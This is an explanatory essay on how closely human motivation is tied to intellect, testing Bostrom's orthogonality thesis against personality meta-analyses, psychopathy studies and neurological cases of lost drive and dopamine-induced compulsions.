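# How closely human motivation is tied to human intellect, and whether the orthogonality thesis holds for brains

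## What did Ngo ask, and what would the orthogonality thesis mean for a brain?

People differ in how well they think, what they want, and how hard they pursue it. Psychologists and neurologists study how much intellect and motivation depend on each other. The question also matters to people who worry about advanced AI, because it is unclear whether a very intelligent machine would come to want anything a human would recognise as worthwhile.

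In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of 30 questions that bear on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that could match people across most intellectual work) but probably need expertise from outside AI. In one entry, Ngo asks "how closely linked is the human motivational system to our intellectual capabilities" and to what extent the "orthogonality thesis" applies to human-like brains. Ngo also asks what we can learn from the range of human motivation, including the variation that brain disorders cause.

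Ngo lists the question under the heading "Solving safety problems", between one about how best to convey goals to an AI and one about which features of the ancestral environment did most to produce human empathy and altruism. So Ngo's interest seems to be practical, in where a mind's goals come from and whether someone building a mind could use the answer. Ngo doesn't answer the question in the post or explain what would count as an answer. The missing explanation is a problem because the question can mean several things, some much easier to answer than others.

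### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. It says that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal"), with a possible agent at nearly every point. One such agent would be a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

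Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom in choosing the ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he does not care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because he might be a superb planner who schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays. Someone could define intelligence more broadly, so that it requires sensible goals, but that definition would not limit what the man could achieve by planning.

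The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked. It also doesn't imply anything about which goals are common. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that readers slide from "almost any pairing is possible" to "intelligence tells you almost nothing about motives", partly because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals; with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Those numbers are far too small to measure how common the confusion is. But even if any pairing is possible, intelligence and goals can still be correlated, just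 as a person of any height can speak any language, yet Dutch speakers are taller on average than Indonesian speakers.

Even as a claim about possibility the thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind has no room for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Most of the philosophical resistance comes from elsewhere, though. Perhaps enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs with it, about right and wrong for instance, and perhaps those beliefs would bring motives. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action always needs some desire as well. If Hume was right, the objection fails. But Hume's view is contested, and Bostrom does not want the thesis to stand or fall with it, so the paper gives three ways in which it could survive without Hume:

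- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever pull its beliefs exert.
- Even unlimited intelligence might not lead an agent to the particular beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

The last of these doesn't help in the case of a brain, because a human-like brain has beliefs and desires if anything does. The other two still apply, and the one about overriding desires seems quite ordinary, since a smoker can sincerely believe that smoking is a mistake and still smoke.

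Bostrom says little about actual people. Stuart Armstrong says more in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a later defence of a narrower version of the thesis. Armstrong begins with scientists, the stock example of clever people, and finds their politics and ethics "all over the map". The examples include the left-wing Oppenheimer, the right-wing von Neumann, the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and a few, such as Ted Kaczynski and Shirō Ishii, who did real evil. This is thin evidence, because Armstrong picked the names and didn't compare them with less gifted people, and Armstrong claims only that the examples "hint" at independence. The list does count against the idea that high intelligence pushes everyone into one moral outlook.

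Armstrong's broader argument is an inventory of human motives, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers, foot-fetishists and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. If even one person ever had a goal, however bizarre, then people who could build a human-level AI could presumably build one with that goal. For brains the inference is shorter, since the person with the goal already has a brain. The inventory has two weaknesses for Ngo's purposes. It doesn't show which motives occur at which level of ability, and it may look more varied than it is. Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different but whose brains would look almost the same under a microscope. He thinks human beings form a small and fairly tight cluster among all possible minds, while Armstrong calls the space of human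 motives vast. Both can be right, but then the variety among people is only a small part of the range the thesis covers.

It is fairly clear that human intellect can serve almost any goal as a means to something else. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, describes imaginary aliens who pay a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so the ability to plan does not depend on what the plan is for. Armstrong makes a similar point with a gun to the head, which changes what a person works for but not their ability, and adds that hostages sometimes adopt their captor's aims as their own. This suggests that what people want for its own sake can change too, but a hostage who comes to sympathise with a bank robber still has recognisably human loyalties. These examples do not show whether a human brain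 could want paperclips for their own sake, all its life, without payment or threat.

The orthogonality thesis could be true and still leave Ngo's question about brains open. According to Arbital, the thesis claims that some possible agent design has the goal in question, but a particular design may not be orthogonal. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a mathematical blueprint for an agent that can care only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that would be hard to adapt to care about diamonds in the outside world. Brains might have their own restrictions. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis for machines but grants that intelligence and final goals might be orthogonal in AI "but not in humans".

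### Motivation and intellect in a person

Motivation has two parts. Direction is what a person wants, and drive is how strongly wanting it moves them to act. Two students who both want to become doctors have the same direction, but if only one of them ever opens a textbook, their drive differs. Brain researchers make much the same distinction. The review *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* separates the directional side of motivated behaviour, towards or away from particular things, from an activational side that covers vigour and persistence. The two can vary separately, which *Dopamine promotes instrumental motivation, but reduces reward-related vigour* illustrates with pay. Merit pay gives employees a reason to do the specific things that earn it. A guaranteed salary does not, but guaranteed rewards may still energise people, perhaps because it makes sense to be active while rewards are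 plentiful.

The orthogonality thesis is about the direction of motivation, meaning what someone wants, but some of the most striking disorders of motivation mainly affect drive. In auto-activation deficit, for instance, people with damage deep in both sides of the brain stop acting unless someone prompts them. This does not by itself show that they have come to want different things.

Intellect also needs to be divided, into general intelligence and executive function. General intelligence is what different mental tests measure in common. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend also to be good at completing visual patterns. Executive function covers planning, switching between tasks and self-control, which ordinary intelligence tests capture only in part. Cooking three dishes so that they are ready together, while the phone keeps ringing, takes a good deal of executive function,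 and some people who excel at crosswords do it badly. Bostrom's "intelligence" covers parts of both, since it includes planning. A patient who keeps a high test score but can no longer plan a day has therefore lost some intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and is not clear evidence that intellect can survive a change in motives.

"Final goal" is the hardest of these terms to apply to people. Bostrom notes that someone may decide to have a child without much liking children, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. If so, people acquire final goals during their lives, sometimes on purpose. The forum post *Are we all misaligned?* raises the possibility that a human mind consists of parts with contradictory goals and does not maximise any single thing. Dung suggests avoiding these difficulties by counting only basic biological drives as final goals in humans. These would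 include wanting to breathe, which nobody gives up through reasoning.

If human final goals are only air, food and the like, then clever and dull people share almost all of them, and intellect plays no part in setting them. The claim that goals are independent of intellect would then be easy to defend but not very interesting. If final goals also include devotion to a child or to number theory, then intellect plainly plays some part, because nobody can love number theory without understanding some of it. This broader definition is closer to what people usually mean when they ask what somebody wants out of life, and it leaves open how large a part intellect plays.

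### Four readings of the question

With those terms in place, Ngo's question splits into at least four:

1. Possibility: could a human-like brain of any ability have any final goal?
2. Statistics: do ability and motives go together among actual people?
3. Separability: can damage or drugs change motivation while intellect stays as it was, or the other way round?
4. Construction: does a capable intellect need particular motives in order to grow?

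The claim about what is possible and the claim about statistics need different evidence. One ruthless genius is enough to show that genius does not rule out ruthlessness, and no number of kind geniuses could show that it does. But one person is almost no evidence of a statistical link, so researchers need large samples to look for one. They might find that cleverer people want different things on average, or that cleverer people's wants are more alike than other people's. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls the second pattern convergence and distinguishes it from correlation.

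Showing that two abilities are separable in the brain requires evidence from patients, preferably a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another loses B but keeps A. Similarly, if one television loses only its sound and another loses only its picture, that suggests sound and picture depend on partly separate parts. A single broken set would be weaker evidence, since the picture might be sturdier and fail later from the same fault. Armstrong assumes some separability when restricting the argument to intelligent agents, on the ground that it is always possible to make an agent stupider. That may be fair for software, but a brain injury that lowers intellect might also remove some of the person's motives.

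An answer to one reading doesn't settle the others. Among cars on the road, headlight brightness is unrelated to radio clarity, yet a flat battery disables both. Similarly, ability and motives could be uncorrelated across the population and still depend on the same brain tissue. Even if adults can lose a motive without losing ability, they may have needed that motive to develop the ability. An adult who goes deaf keeps the spoken language they already have, while a child born deaf seldom learns to speak without a great deal of help. If intellect depends on curiosity in the same way, a stroke could abolish a professor's curiosity and leave their reasoning intact, although an infant without curiosity would never have grown into a professor.

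The orthogonality thesis looks most vulnerable as a claim about how minds are built. According to Dung, an opponent has to show that some problem-solving skills can't be had or learned without particular final goals, and the usual objections don't attempt this. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests, partly on the basis of psychopaths' cognitive deficits, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Dung replies that a mind can understand morality perfectly well and not care about it. Even a proven requirement of this kind might constrain final goals rather little. For example, a growing mind might need curiosity, but the adult could still choose to practice medicine or to poison people.

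The answer matters for safety because engineers might one day build a brain-like AGI, one that learns and thinks by principles similar to the human brain's. If human motives came with a capable intellect, the designers would have less to build in deliberately. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AGI, doesn't expect this. In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, he takes high-functioning sociopaths as a sign that brain-like algorithms can run without any inherent motive for compassion, and argues that designers would have to add one, which nobody yet knows how to do. Even if human motives did come with intellect, designers would still have some work to do, because the serial killers in Armstrong's inventory had human motives too.

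## Do more intelligent people want different things?

On average they do, but the differences are small. More intelligent people tend to be more interested in ideas, and they give to charity and vote more often. They don't score much higher on kindness or ambition on most questionnaires, and IQ is a poor predictor of what a person cares about.

### Personality and test scores

Most of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires, which measure what people want only indirectly. Psychologists usually group the answers into the "Big Five" broad traits: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions). *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, covering 272 samples and 162,636 people. It compared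 intelligence with the five broad traits, the narrower traits that make them up, and answers to single questions.

Of the Big Five personality traits, openness had the strongest link to intelligence, with a correlation of .20 after correcting for measurement error. Neuroticism came next, at −.09. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

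A correlation of .20 means that ability accounts for only 4% of the variation in openness (0.20² = 0.04). Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people are spread around the average), so their expected openness is 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average. But people with that IQ still differ from one another in openness almost as much as everyone else does, with a spread of √(1 − 0.04), or 98% of the normal one. If openness follows a bell curve, about a third of them are less open than the average person.

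The same small slope seems to hold among very able people. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* cites a meta-analytic estimate that gifted people score 0.47 standard deviations higher on openness, close to the 0.4 in the example. This gives no sign of a threshold of intelligence above which personality changes abruptly.

The other three traits have almost no link with intelligence. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) report correlations of −.01 for agreeableness, .01 for conscientiousness and −.02 for extraversion, each based on more than 300,000 people. *Conscientiousness and cognitive abilities*, a separate meta-analysis of 81 studies, found a correlation of .02 for conscientiousness. The agreeableness result matters most for the orthogonality thesis, because if intelligence brought concern for other people with it, one would expect more intelligent people to be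 more agreeable.

Broad traits can hide differences, though, because each averages several narrower traits, called facets, which may have different or even opposite links with ability. Anglim and colleagues found that facets explained more than twice as much of the variation in intelligence as broad traits did, but still only a small share. Within openness, intellectual engagement and unconventionality had stronger links with intelligence than the other facets did. Sociability and orderliness were negatively linked with intelligence.

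Stanek and Ones cover the facets in the most detail. They sorted 60,690 correlations into 3,543 meta-analyses, using, by the count of the psychologist Stewart-Williams, 1,235 studies of more than two million people. Some of their results depend heavily on a single study, Project Talent, a huge survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, they therefore repeated the calculations without it. These are the corrected correlations with general intelligence for the traits closest to motives:

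| Trait | All studies | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | .40 | .40 |
| Curiosity | .17 | .17 |
| Achievement striving | .04 | .04 |
| Industriousness | .32 | .13 |
| Compassion | .26 | −.01 |

The link between intelligence and compassion vanishes without Project Talent, the survey that supplied all but 3,021 of the 357,568 people behind the figure of .26. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones suggest that the link exists because compassion builds up social credit, which makes up for the effort it takes. But the link may not be real. Project Talent was a representative sample and the other sixteen were small, which is a reason to trust the larger figure. But the survey also produces much of the link between intelligence and several other attractive traits, such as sociability, tidiness and an even temper. The brighter students may have given more flattering answers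 about themselves, and we can't rule that out with one survey.

Industriousness is modestly linked to intelligence, and achievement striving is almost unrelated to it. Both traits reflect how strongly people are motivated more than what they want, so more intelligent people do not appear to be much more motivated in general.

The remaining difference, an interest in ideas, is a real difference in what people want. But the correlation of .40 probably exaggerates it, because some questionnaires in this area include items about whether people are quick to understand things. Those items measure ability, so accurate answers to them will correlate with test scores. Curiosity, a plainer trait, has a correlation of .17, though that figure comes from only 9,400 people.

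Researchers have also compared people's taste for risk with their cognitive ability. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, a meta-analysis of choices between gambles, found that the link depended on the kind of gamble. There was no relationship when people stood to lose money, or when they might either win or lose. If intelligence changed how much people dislike risk itself, we would expect a more consistent link.

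### Psychopathy

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for psychopathy, described the psychopath as "usually more clever than the average person". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that later evidence for this view is weak. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, tested the idea with 143 studies of psychopathy and two related traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation).

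Psychopathy had a correlation of −.075 with intelligence across 34,253 people. Machiavellianism and narcissism both had correlations of about .02, which are not distinguishable from zero, though the samples were much smaller. People with these traits are therefore about as intelligent as other people, so the existence of the high-functioning sociopaths Byrnes mentions is not very surprising statistically.

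The small negative link between psychopathy and intelligence comes from psychopathy's impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side. Superficial charm, manipulation and a sense of grandeur were unrelated to intelligence. This suggests that the link has more to do with self-control than with what psychopaths want. It may also come partly from sampling, because the standard psychopathy checklist is mostly used in prisons, and more intelligent psychopaths may be better at staying out of them.

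One result in Michels's paper fits less well with the others. Seven research teams supplied their raw data, covering 966 people. Most of these datasets showed correlations of around −.1, but when Michels merged them, the correlation was −.32. Michels suspects that each study had covered too narrow a range of people to show the full link. The merged figure could also reflect differences between the seven groups, since combining a high-scoring group with a low-scoring one can produce a correlation. Michels trusts the main analysis more, which includes far more studies, and that seems right.

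### Generosity and cooperation

Intelligent people appear more prosocial in records of their behaviour than in the questionnaires. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) used Swedish registers covering about 1.2 million men who had taken an intelligence test for military service at 18 or 19. Decades later, the men with higher scores were more likely to give to charity, to vote in the 2009 European election and to live in a household with an environmentally friendly car. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to donate as men with the lowest.

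For each additional standard deviation of ability, the chance of donating rose by 7.1 percentage points, or 41% of the average rate. The increase was 12.8 points (30%) for voting and 1.7 points (14%) for cars. These effects look much larger than the correlations for personality mostly because Elinder and Erixson express them as percentages. As correlations, they are roughly .19 for donating, .26 for voting and .05 for cars. In a smaller survey of 581 of the men, those one standard deviation higher in ability reported, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more altruism.

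Some of this must come from family background, since clever children often have well-off parents who vote and give. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared the twins within 5,890 pairs to see whether the higher-scoring twin behaved differently from his brother. The differences shrank to 4.7 points for donating and 4.8 for voting. The result for cars was only just statistically significant in the working paper and, according to the news site PsyPost, is not significant in the version published in 2025. Non-identical twins also differ in their genes, so the comparison removes only part of the inherited background.

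These findings don't clearly show that more intelligent people care more about others. The study counts a vote as prosocial whichever party receives it, and following European politics is easier for someone who reads quickly. Donating is easier for a rich person than a poor one, although controlling for income, education and family situation barely changed the twin results. Elinder and Erixson list several other possible reasons for the link. More intelligent people may understand others' needs better, reason their way to an ethical view, or see more clearly how generosity brings favours in return.

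Laboratory games can help distinguish caring about others from calculating one's own gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When the same two people play many rounds, a player who betrays the other may lose their cooperation in later rounds. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of repeated games at different colleges, which found 5–8% more cooperation for every 100 points on a college's average SAT score.

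In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) put people into groups of higher and lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar. The groups cooperated about equally at the start, but over time cooperation became almost complete in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. If the more intelligent players had simply cared more about their partners, they should have been more generous from the first round. The effect was also strong in games where a quick gain would lead to a later loss, which is where foresight helps most. Agreeableness also raised cooperation, but its effect soon faded.

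Two other findings support this. The link with intelligence is inconsistent when players have less reason to worry about the future, as when one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Of the nine experiments on giving that Elinder and Erixson list, brighter people gave less in four and more in three, with no difference in the other two. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because brighter players put less trust in partners who were less able. In another game, where the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the brighter ones tried to force the outcome they preferred.

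There is some evidence that more intelligent people also care more about others. A survey described in PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* found that taking other people's perspectives and feeling concern for them partly accounted for the link between reasoning ability and helpful behaviour. But participants rated their own empathy and helpfulness, and people who like to think of themselves as kind may give high ratings to both.

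More intelligent players seem to cooperate more in repeated games mostly because they better understand their own interests. They are using intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, to pursue goals they already had. Charity is harder to explain this way, because a famine victim abroad can't return the favour, so intelligence may also be linked to actual concern for others. The near-zero figures for agreeableness and compassion suggest that any such link is weak.

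### Why the correlations might mislead

People who don't care how they do on an intelligence test may not try, so motives could correlate with scores even if they had nothing to do with ability. The size of this problem depends on how much effort affects scores, and estimates of that effect differ. *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (Duckworth et al., 2011) pooled experiments that offered people rewards for doing well, and found an average gain of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. *Effort Impacts IQ Test Scores in a Minor Way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) studied healthy adult volunteers and found only a small effect of effort.

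The personality results fit the smaller estimate better, because conscientious people don't get noticeably higher scores. They should if effort on the day made a large difference, assuming they are also conscientious about tests. Effort is even less likely to have distorted the Swedish findings, because a good score led to a more attractive position during compulsory military service, which gave most of the young men a reason to try.

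Anxiety might distort scores too. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of −.20 between test anxiety and general intelligence. Nerves may lower people's scores, but people who usually do badly on tests also have good reason to be nervous.

The second difficulty is the direction of cause and effect. According to investment theories in psychology, people build up knowledge by applying their abilities to what interests them. A curious child reads more, learns more words and, years later, does better on a vocabulary test. The correlation between curiosity and intelligence would then partly reflect the effect of curiosity on test scores rather than the effect of intelligence on what people want.

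If that is right, openness should correlate more strongly with crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge) than with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Anglim and colleagues found this, but the results from Stanek and Ones fit the prediction less well. Openness correlates only .09 with their overall measure of fluid ability, but .20 with induction, a form of fluid ability that involves working out a rule from examples. So investment probably explains some of the link but not all of it. Influence could also run the other way, since people tend to enjoy what they are good at, and a child who finds reading easy has more reason to pick up a book.

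Stanek and Ones suggest a similar process for industriousness, which may help people persist with learning. They also discuss a "compensation" hypothesis, in which less able people become more orderly because they need the structure. If so, ability would shape habits, though keeping things tidy is hardly a final goal.

### What the averages leave out

Stanek and Ones define personality as what a person typically does, thinks and feels. These habits are only loosely connected to final goals. A surgeon and a drug trafficker could give identical answers about how hard they work, how much they like new ideas and how often they feel anxious. Two people could also give to the same charity, one out of pity and the other to impress a neighbour. A personality questionnaire might therefore miss a large difference in final goals, or find different habits in people who want the same things.

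Correlations also can't show convergence, because the spread of wants could narrow among the most able while the average stayed exactly where it was.

A more basic limit is that correlations can only be found between things that vary. Nearly everyone in these samples presumably wants company, comfort and others' respect. Even if human intellect could not work without one of those wants, the correlation between the two might be zero, because the samples would include almost nobody without the want to serve as a comparison. Larger samples don't solve this because, as Bostrom points out, human minds form a tight cluster, and a survey of a million Swedes still samples only that cluster. People who have lost an ordinary motive through injury or disease offer a comparison that surveys of the general population can't.

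## What happens to intellect when brain damage or drugs change motivation?

Brain damage can take away nearly all of a person's drive but leave most of their measured intelligence intact. Drugs can give people strong new urges with little effect on their intellect. But executive function is often impaired too, and one famous patient kept excellent test scores while he made very poor practical decisions.

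### Lost drive

In 1981 a 25-year-old businessman became almost completely inactive after a wasp sting damaged his brain. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) describes how he would lie awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and taking no interest in anybody, but could play bridge at a high level when someone prompted him. The neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues, who first reported the syndrome, described three patients with it in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984). All three had normal intellectual abilities and could act normally if someone stimulated them.

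This is auto-activation deficit, which usually follows damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start and select actions. The patients are not paralysed, and they don't usually seem sad or bored. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, mentions a 19-year-old woman whose parents found her badly sunburnt on a beach. She had lain down under an umbrella and stayed in the same place after its shadow moved.

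Many of these patients report that their minds are blank when they are left alone. According to Medical Xpress (2013), they can often do sums, sing or recall memories if someone asks them to, and some still dream. So the dreamers' brains can produce images and stories without prompting, at least during sleep.

One of Habib's patients was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and fine food. After small strokes in the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, he lost interest in all of it within a few weeks. In seven years of appointments he never started a conversation. He sat in silence until the neurologist asked him something, then answered briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said "nothing".

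The professor's memory and concentration were normal, and his general intellectual functioning was still high. But he did very badly on the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to work out the current rule from the examiner's "right" or "wrong". He had not found the first rule after 50 tries. Lower fluid intelligence fully accounts for poor card sorting in people with frontal lobe damage, so he may have lost some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But he may instead have lacked the drive to keep trying new guesses, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

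It is also unclear whether he lost only drive. He told Habib that he got up, taught and ate because he ought to, "without any liking or enthusiasm". He seems to have kept his old goals as duties. A critic of Hume might say that the professor's beliefs about what he ought to do moved him without any desire. A follower of Hume could reply that he still had a faint desire to do his duty, and the case doesn't provide enough evidence to decide between these views. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, seems to have lost some of his preferences as well. He never asked for food, even after a day without any, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites.

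Schmidt and colleagues tested whether people with auto-activation deficit still register that a reward is worth having. They compared 13 patients with 13 people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease. Everyone squeezed a handgrip, sometimes as hard as the experimenters told them to and sometimes for money, with harder squeezes earning more. Electrodes measured slight changes in sweating, which are a sign of emotional arousal. The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But the people with auto-activation deficit did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake, while those with Parkinson's did. Healthy people squeeze harder for more money even when they can't report how much is on offer, according to *How the brain translates money into force*.

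Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects evaluating a reward from acting to get it. If they are right, the money still matters to these patients in some sense but no longer motivates them to act, which is close to a pure loss of drive. However, sweating is a crude measure because fear or surprise can also cause it.

### Can drive and executive function come apart?

Two patients recovered in opposite ways. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows the first, LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he neither spoke nor did anything unless someone stimulated him. Three years later he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. His score for loss of drive had improved by about 75% since a test at 15 months, but he still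 needed help planning complicated tasks, and most of his scores for executive function were well below normal. On Raven's matrices, a visual-pattern test of fluid intelligence, he scored 99 at 15 months and 92 at three years, where 100 is average.

Some of LD's executive scores also rose, so the contrast is not quite as sharp as this suggests. On a letter-based verbal fluency test, for instance, he went from 3 words to 9, where about 16 is normal. Better drive could explain part of that improvement, since the test requires people to keep coming up with words unprompted.

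The other patient was a travelling salesman who had strokes on both sides of the thalamus, a relay station connected to the basal ganglia. *Loss of psychic self-activation after paramedian bithalamic infarction* (Engelborghs and colleagues, 2000) reports that his apathy did not change during 18 months of follow-up, while most of his other symptoms faded early. Habib, describing the same man, says that his memory and abstract reasoning recovered during the first year, but Engelborghs and colleagues list memory as the exception that did not recover. Even so, his intellect seems to have recovered much more than his drive.

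Riveros and colleagues think that the upper (dorsal) parts of the basal ganglia mainly serve cognition and the lower (ventral) parts mainly serve motivation. LD's damage was heaviest in the upper parts. Riveros and colleagues also cite earlier patients with damage to the globus pallidus, another of the basal ganglia. Two of them form a double dissociation, since one with ventral damage lost motivation but had no executive problems, while one with dorsal damage had executive problems but still acted unprompted. A third patient, whose ventral damage followed a methadone overdose, became depressed and stopped enjoying things but scored normally on cognitive tests, including executive ones.

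The dorsal case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haaxma and colleagues, who reported it in 1993, also found smaller areas of damage next to the globus pallidus and reduced blood flow in several frontal regions, which could have caused the executive problems. This difficulty is common. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellect. In most of them the visible damage seemed confined to the basal ganglia, but scans of seven showed an underactive prefrontal cortex, and two had shrinkage throughout the brain.

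The published cases are also a biased selection, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who has lost his drive but kept his intellect than one who has lost both. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a stroke patient who stopped acting unprompted, had executive problems and made up false memories. The famous cases therefore show that intellect can survive a loss of drive, but not how often it does. Loss of drive is itself far from universal after damage to the basal ganglia. Bhatia and Marsden (1994) pooled reports of such damage in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man*. They found abulia, a loss of initiative and spontaneity, in 28% of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and only 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which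 include the globus pallidus.

### Rewards, effort and dopamine

Drugs can sometimes restore lost drive. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who became apathetic after strokes in both sides of the globus pallidus. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but after moving flats he "couldn't be bothered" to set up his music system. His IQ was in the normal range.

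In one experiment, KD had to move his eyes to a target when a light turned green. The fastest responses earned the most money, so it paid to guess when the light would change and risk a small fine for moving too soon. Healthy people guessed on 42% of trials, but KD guessed on only 8%. Ropinirole, a drug that mimics the brain chemical dopamine, raised this to 45%, and his winnings matched those of the best healthy participant. He also became more talkative and found a job. Practice probably doesn't explain the change, because an earlier dopamine drug had also made him guess much more often, and most of that effect disappeared when he stopped taking it.

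*Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* points out that a person could become apathetic in at least two ways. Rewards might attract them less, or effort might put them off more. Results from KD and from people with Parkinson's disease both fit weaker attraction to rewards. *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* found that apathetic patients were less willing to work mainly when the reward was small.

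More recent work suggests this isn't true of everyone. In *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, Kim, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked 158 healthy people aged 60 to 90 to rate everyday activities, such as watching television or going to the park, and then to choose between pairs of them. More apathetic people gave more weight to effort, but no less weight to reward. More impulsive people gave less weight to effort. The choices were hypothetical, and mild apathy in healthy people may differ from apathy after a stroke.

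If apathy can come from a greater dislike of effort, people may act very differently without any change in what they find worthwhile. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that show how this can work in rats. Animals with reduced dopamine stopped pressing a lever for their preferred food and ate the plain food nearby instead, though they could still tell the rewards apart and still wanted to eat. An observer who looked only at what the rats ate might wrongly conclude that their tastes had changed.

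Dopamine also affects people's willingness to make mental effort. Periche-Tomas and colleagues report that methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine levels, makes healthy people more willing to take on demanding mental tasks. So low test scores in apathetic patients may partly reflect low effort, as they can in healthy people. A lack of motivation to think may also be why prompting helps so much. A patient who has no goal of their own at that moment can still use their intellect to answer a neurologist's question.

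### Changed direction

The class of drugs that helped KD can also give people urges they never had before. In Parkinson's disease, cells that produce dopamine die, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub, Koester and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one of these problems in 13.6%. The rate was 17.1% among those taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest.

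A one-time survey misses people who develop problems later. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients in France and estimated that about half of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who had never taken one. The problems gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs, which is good evidence that the drugs caused them.

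Parkinson's patients with compulsive urges, such as gambling, don't seem to lose much intellect. A meta-analysis by Santangelo, Raimo and Barone (2017) found that they did somewhat worse than other Parkinson's patients at switching between rules and making decisions about rewards, but found no clear difference in most other abilities. These weaknesses might have come before the urges and made them harder to resist.

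It is less clear that agonists create new final goals. They may mostly strengthen existing wants. Most people already like money, sex and food, and Weintraub and colleagues found that compulsive behaviour was more common in people with a family history of gambling problems. Some patients on dopamine drugs also develop punding, spending hours sorting, lining up or dismantling objects for no purpose. One of Laplane's patients with auto-activation deficit felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. These are about the closest medical cases to Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand. But people often do such things compulsively, without valuing them, so the behaviour may not reflect a final goal.

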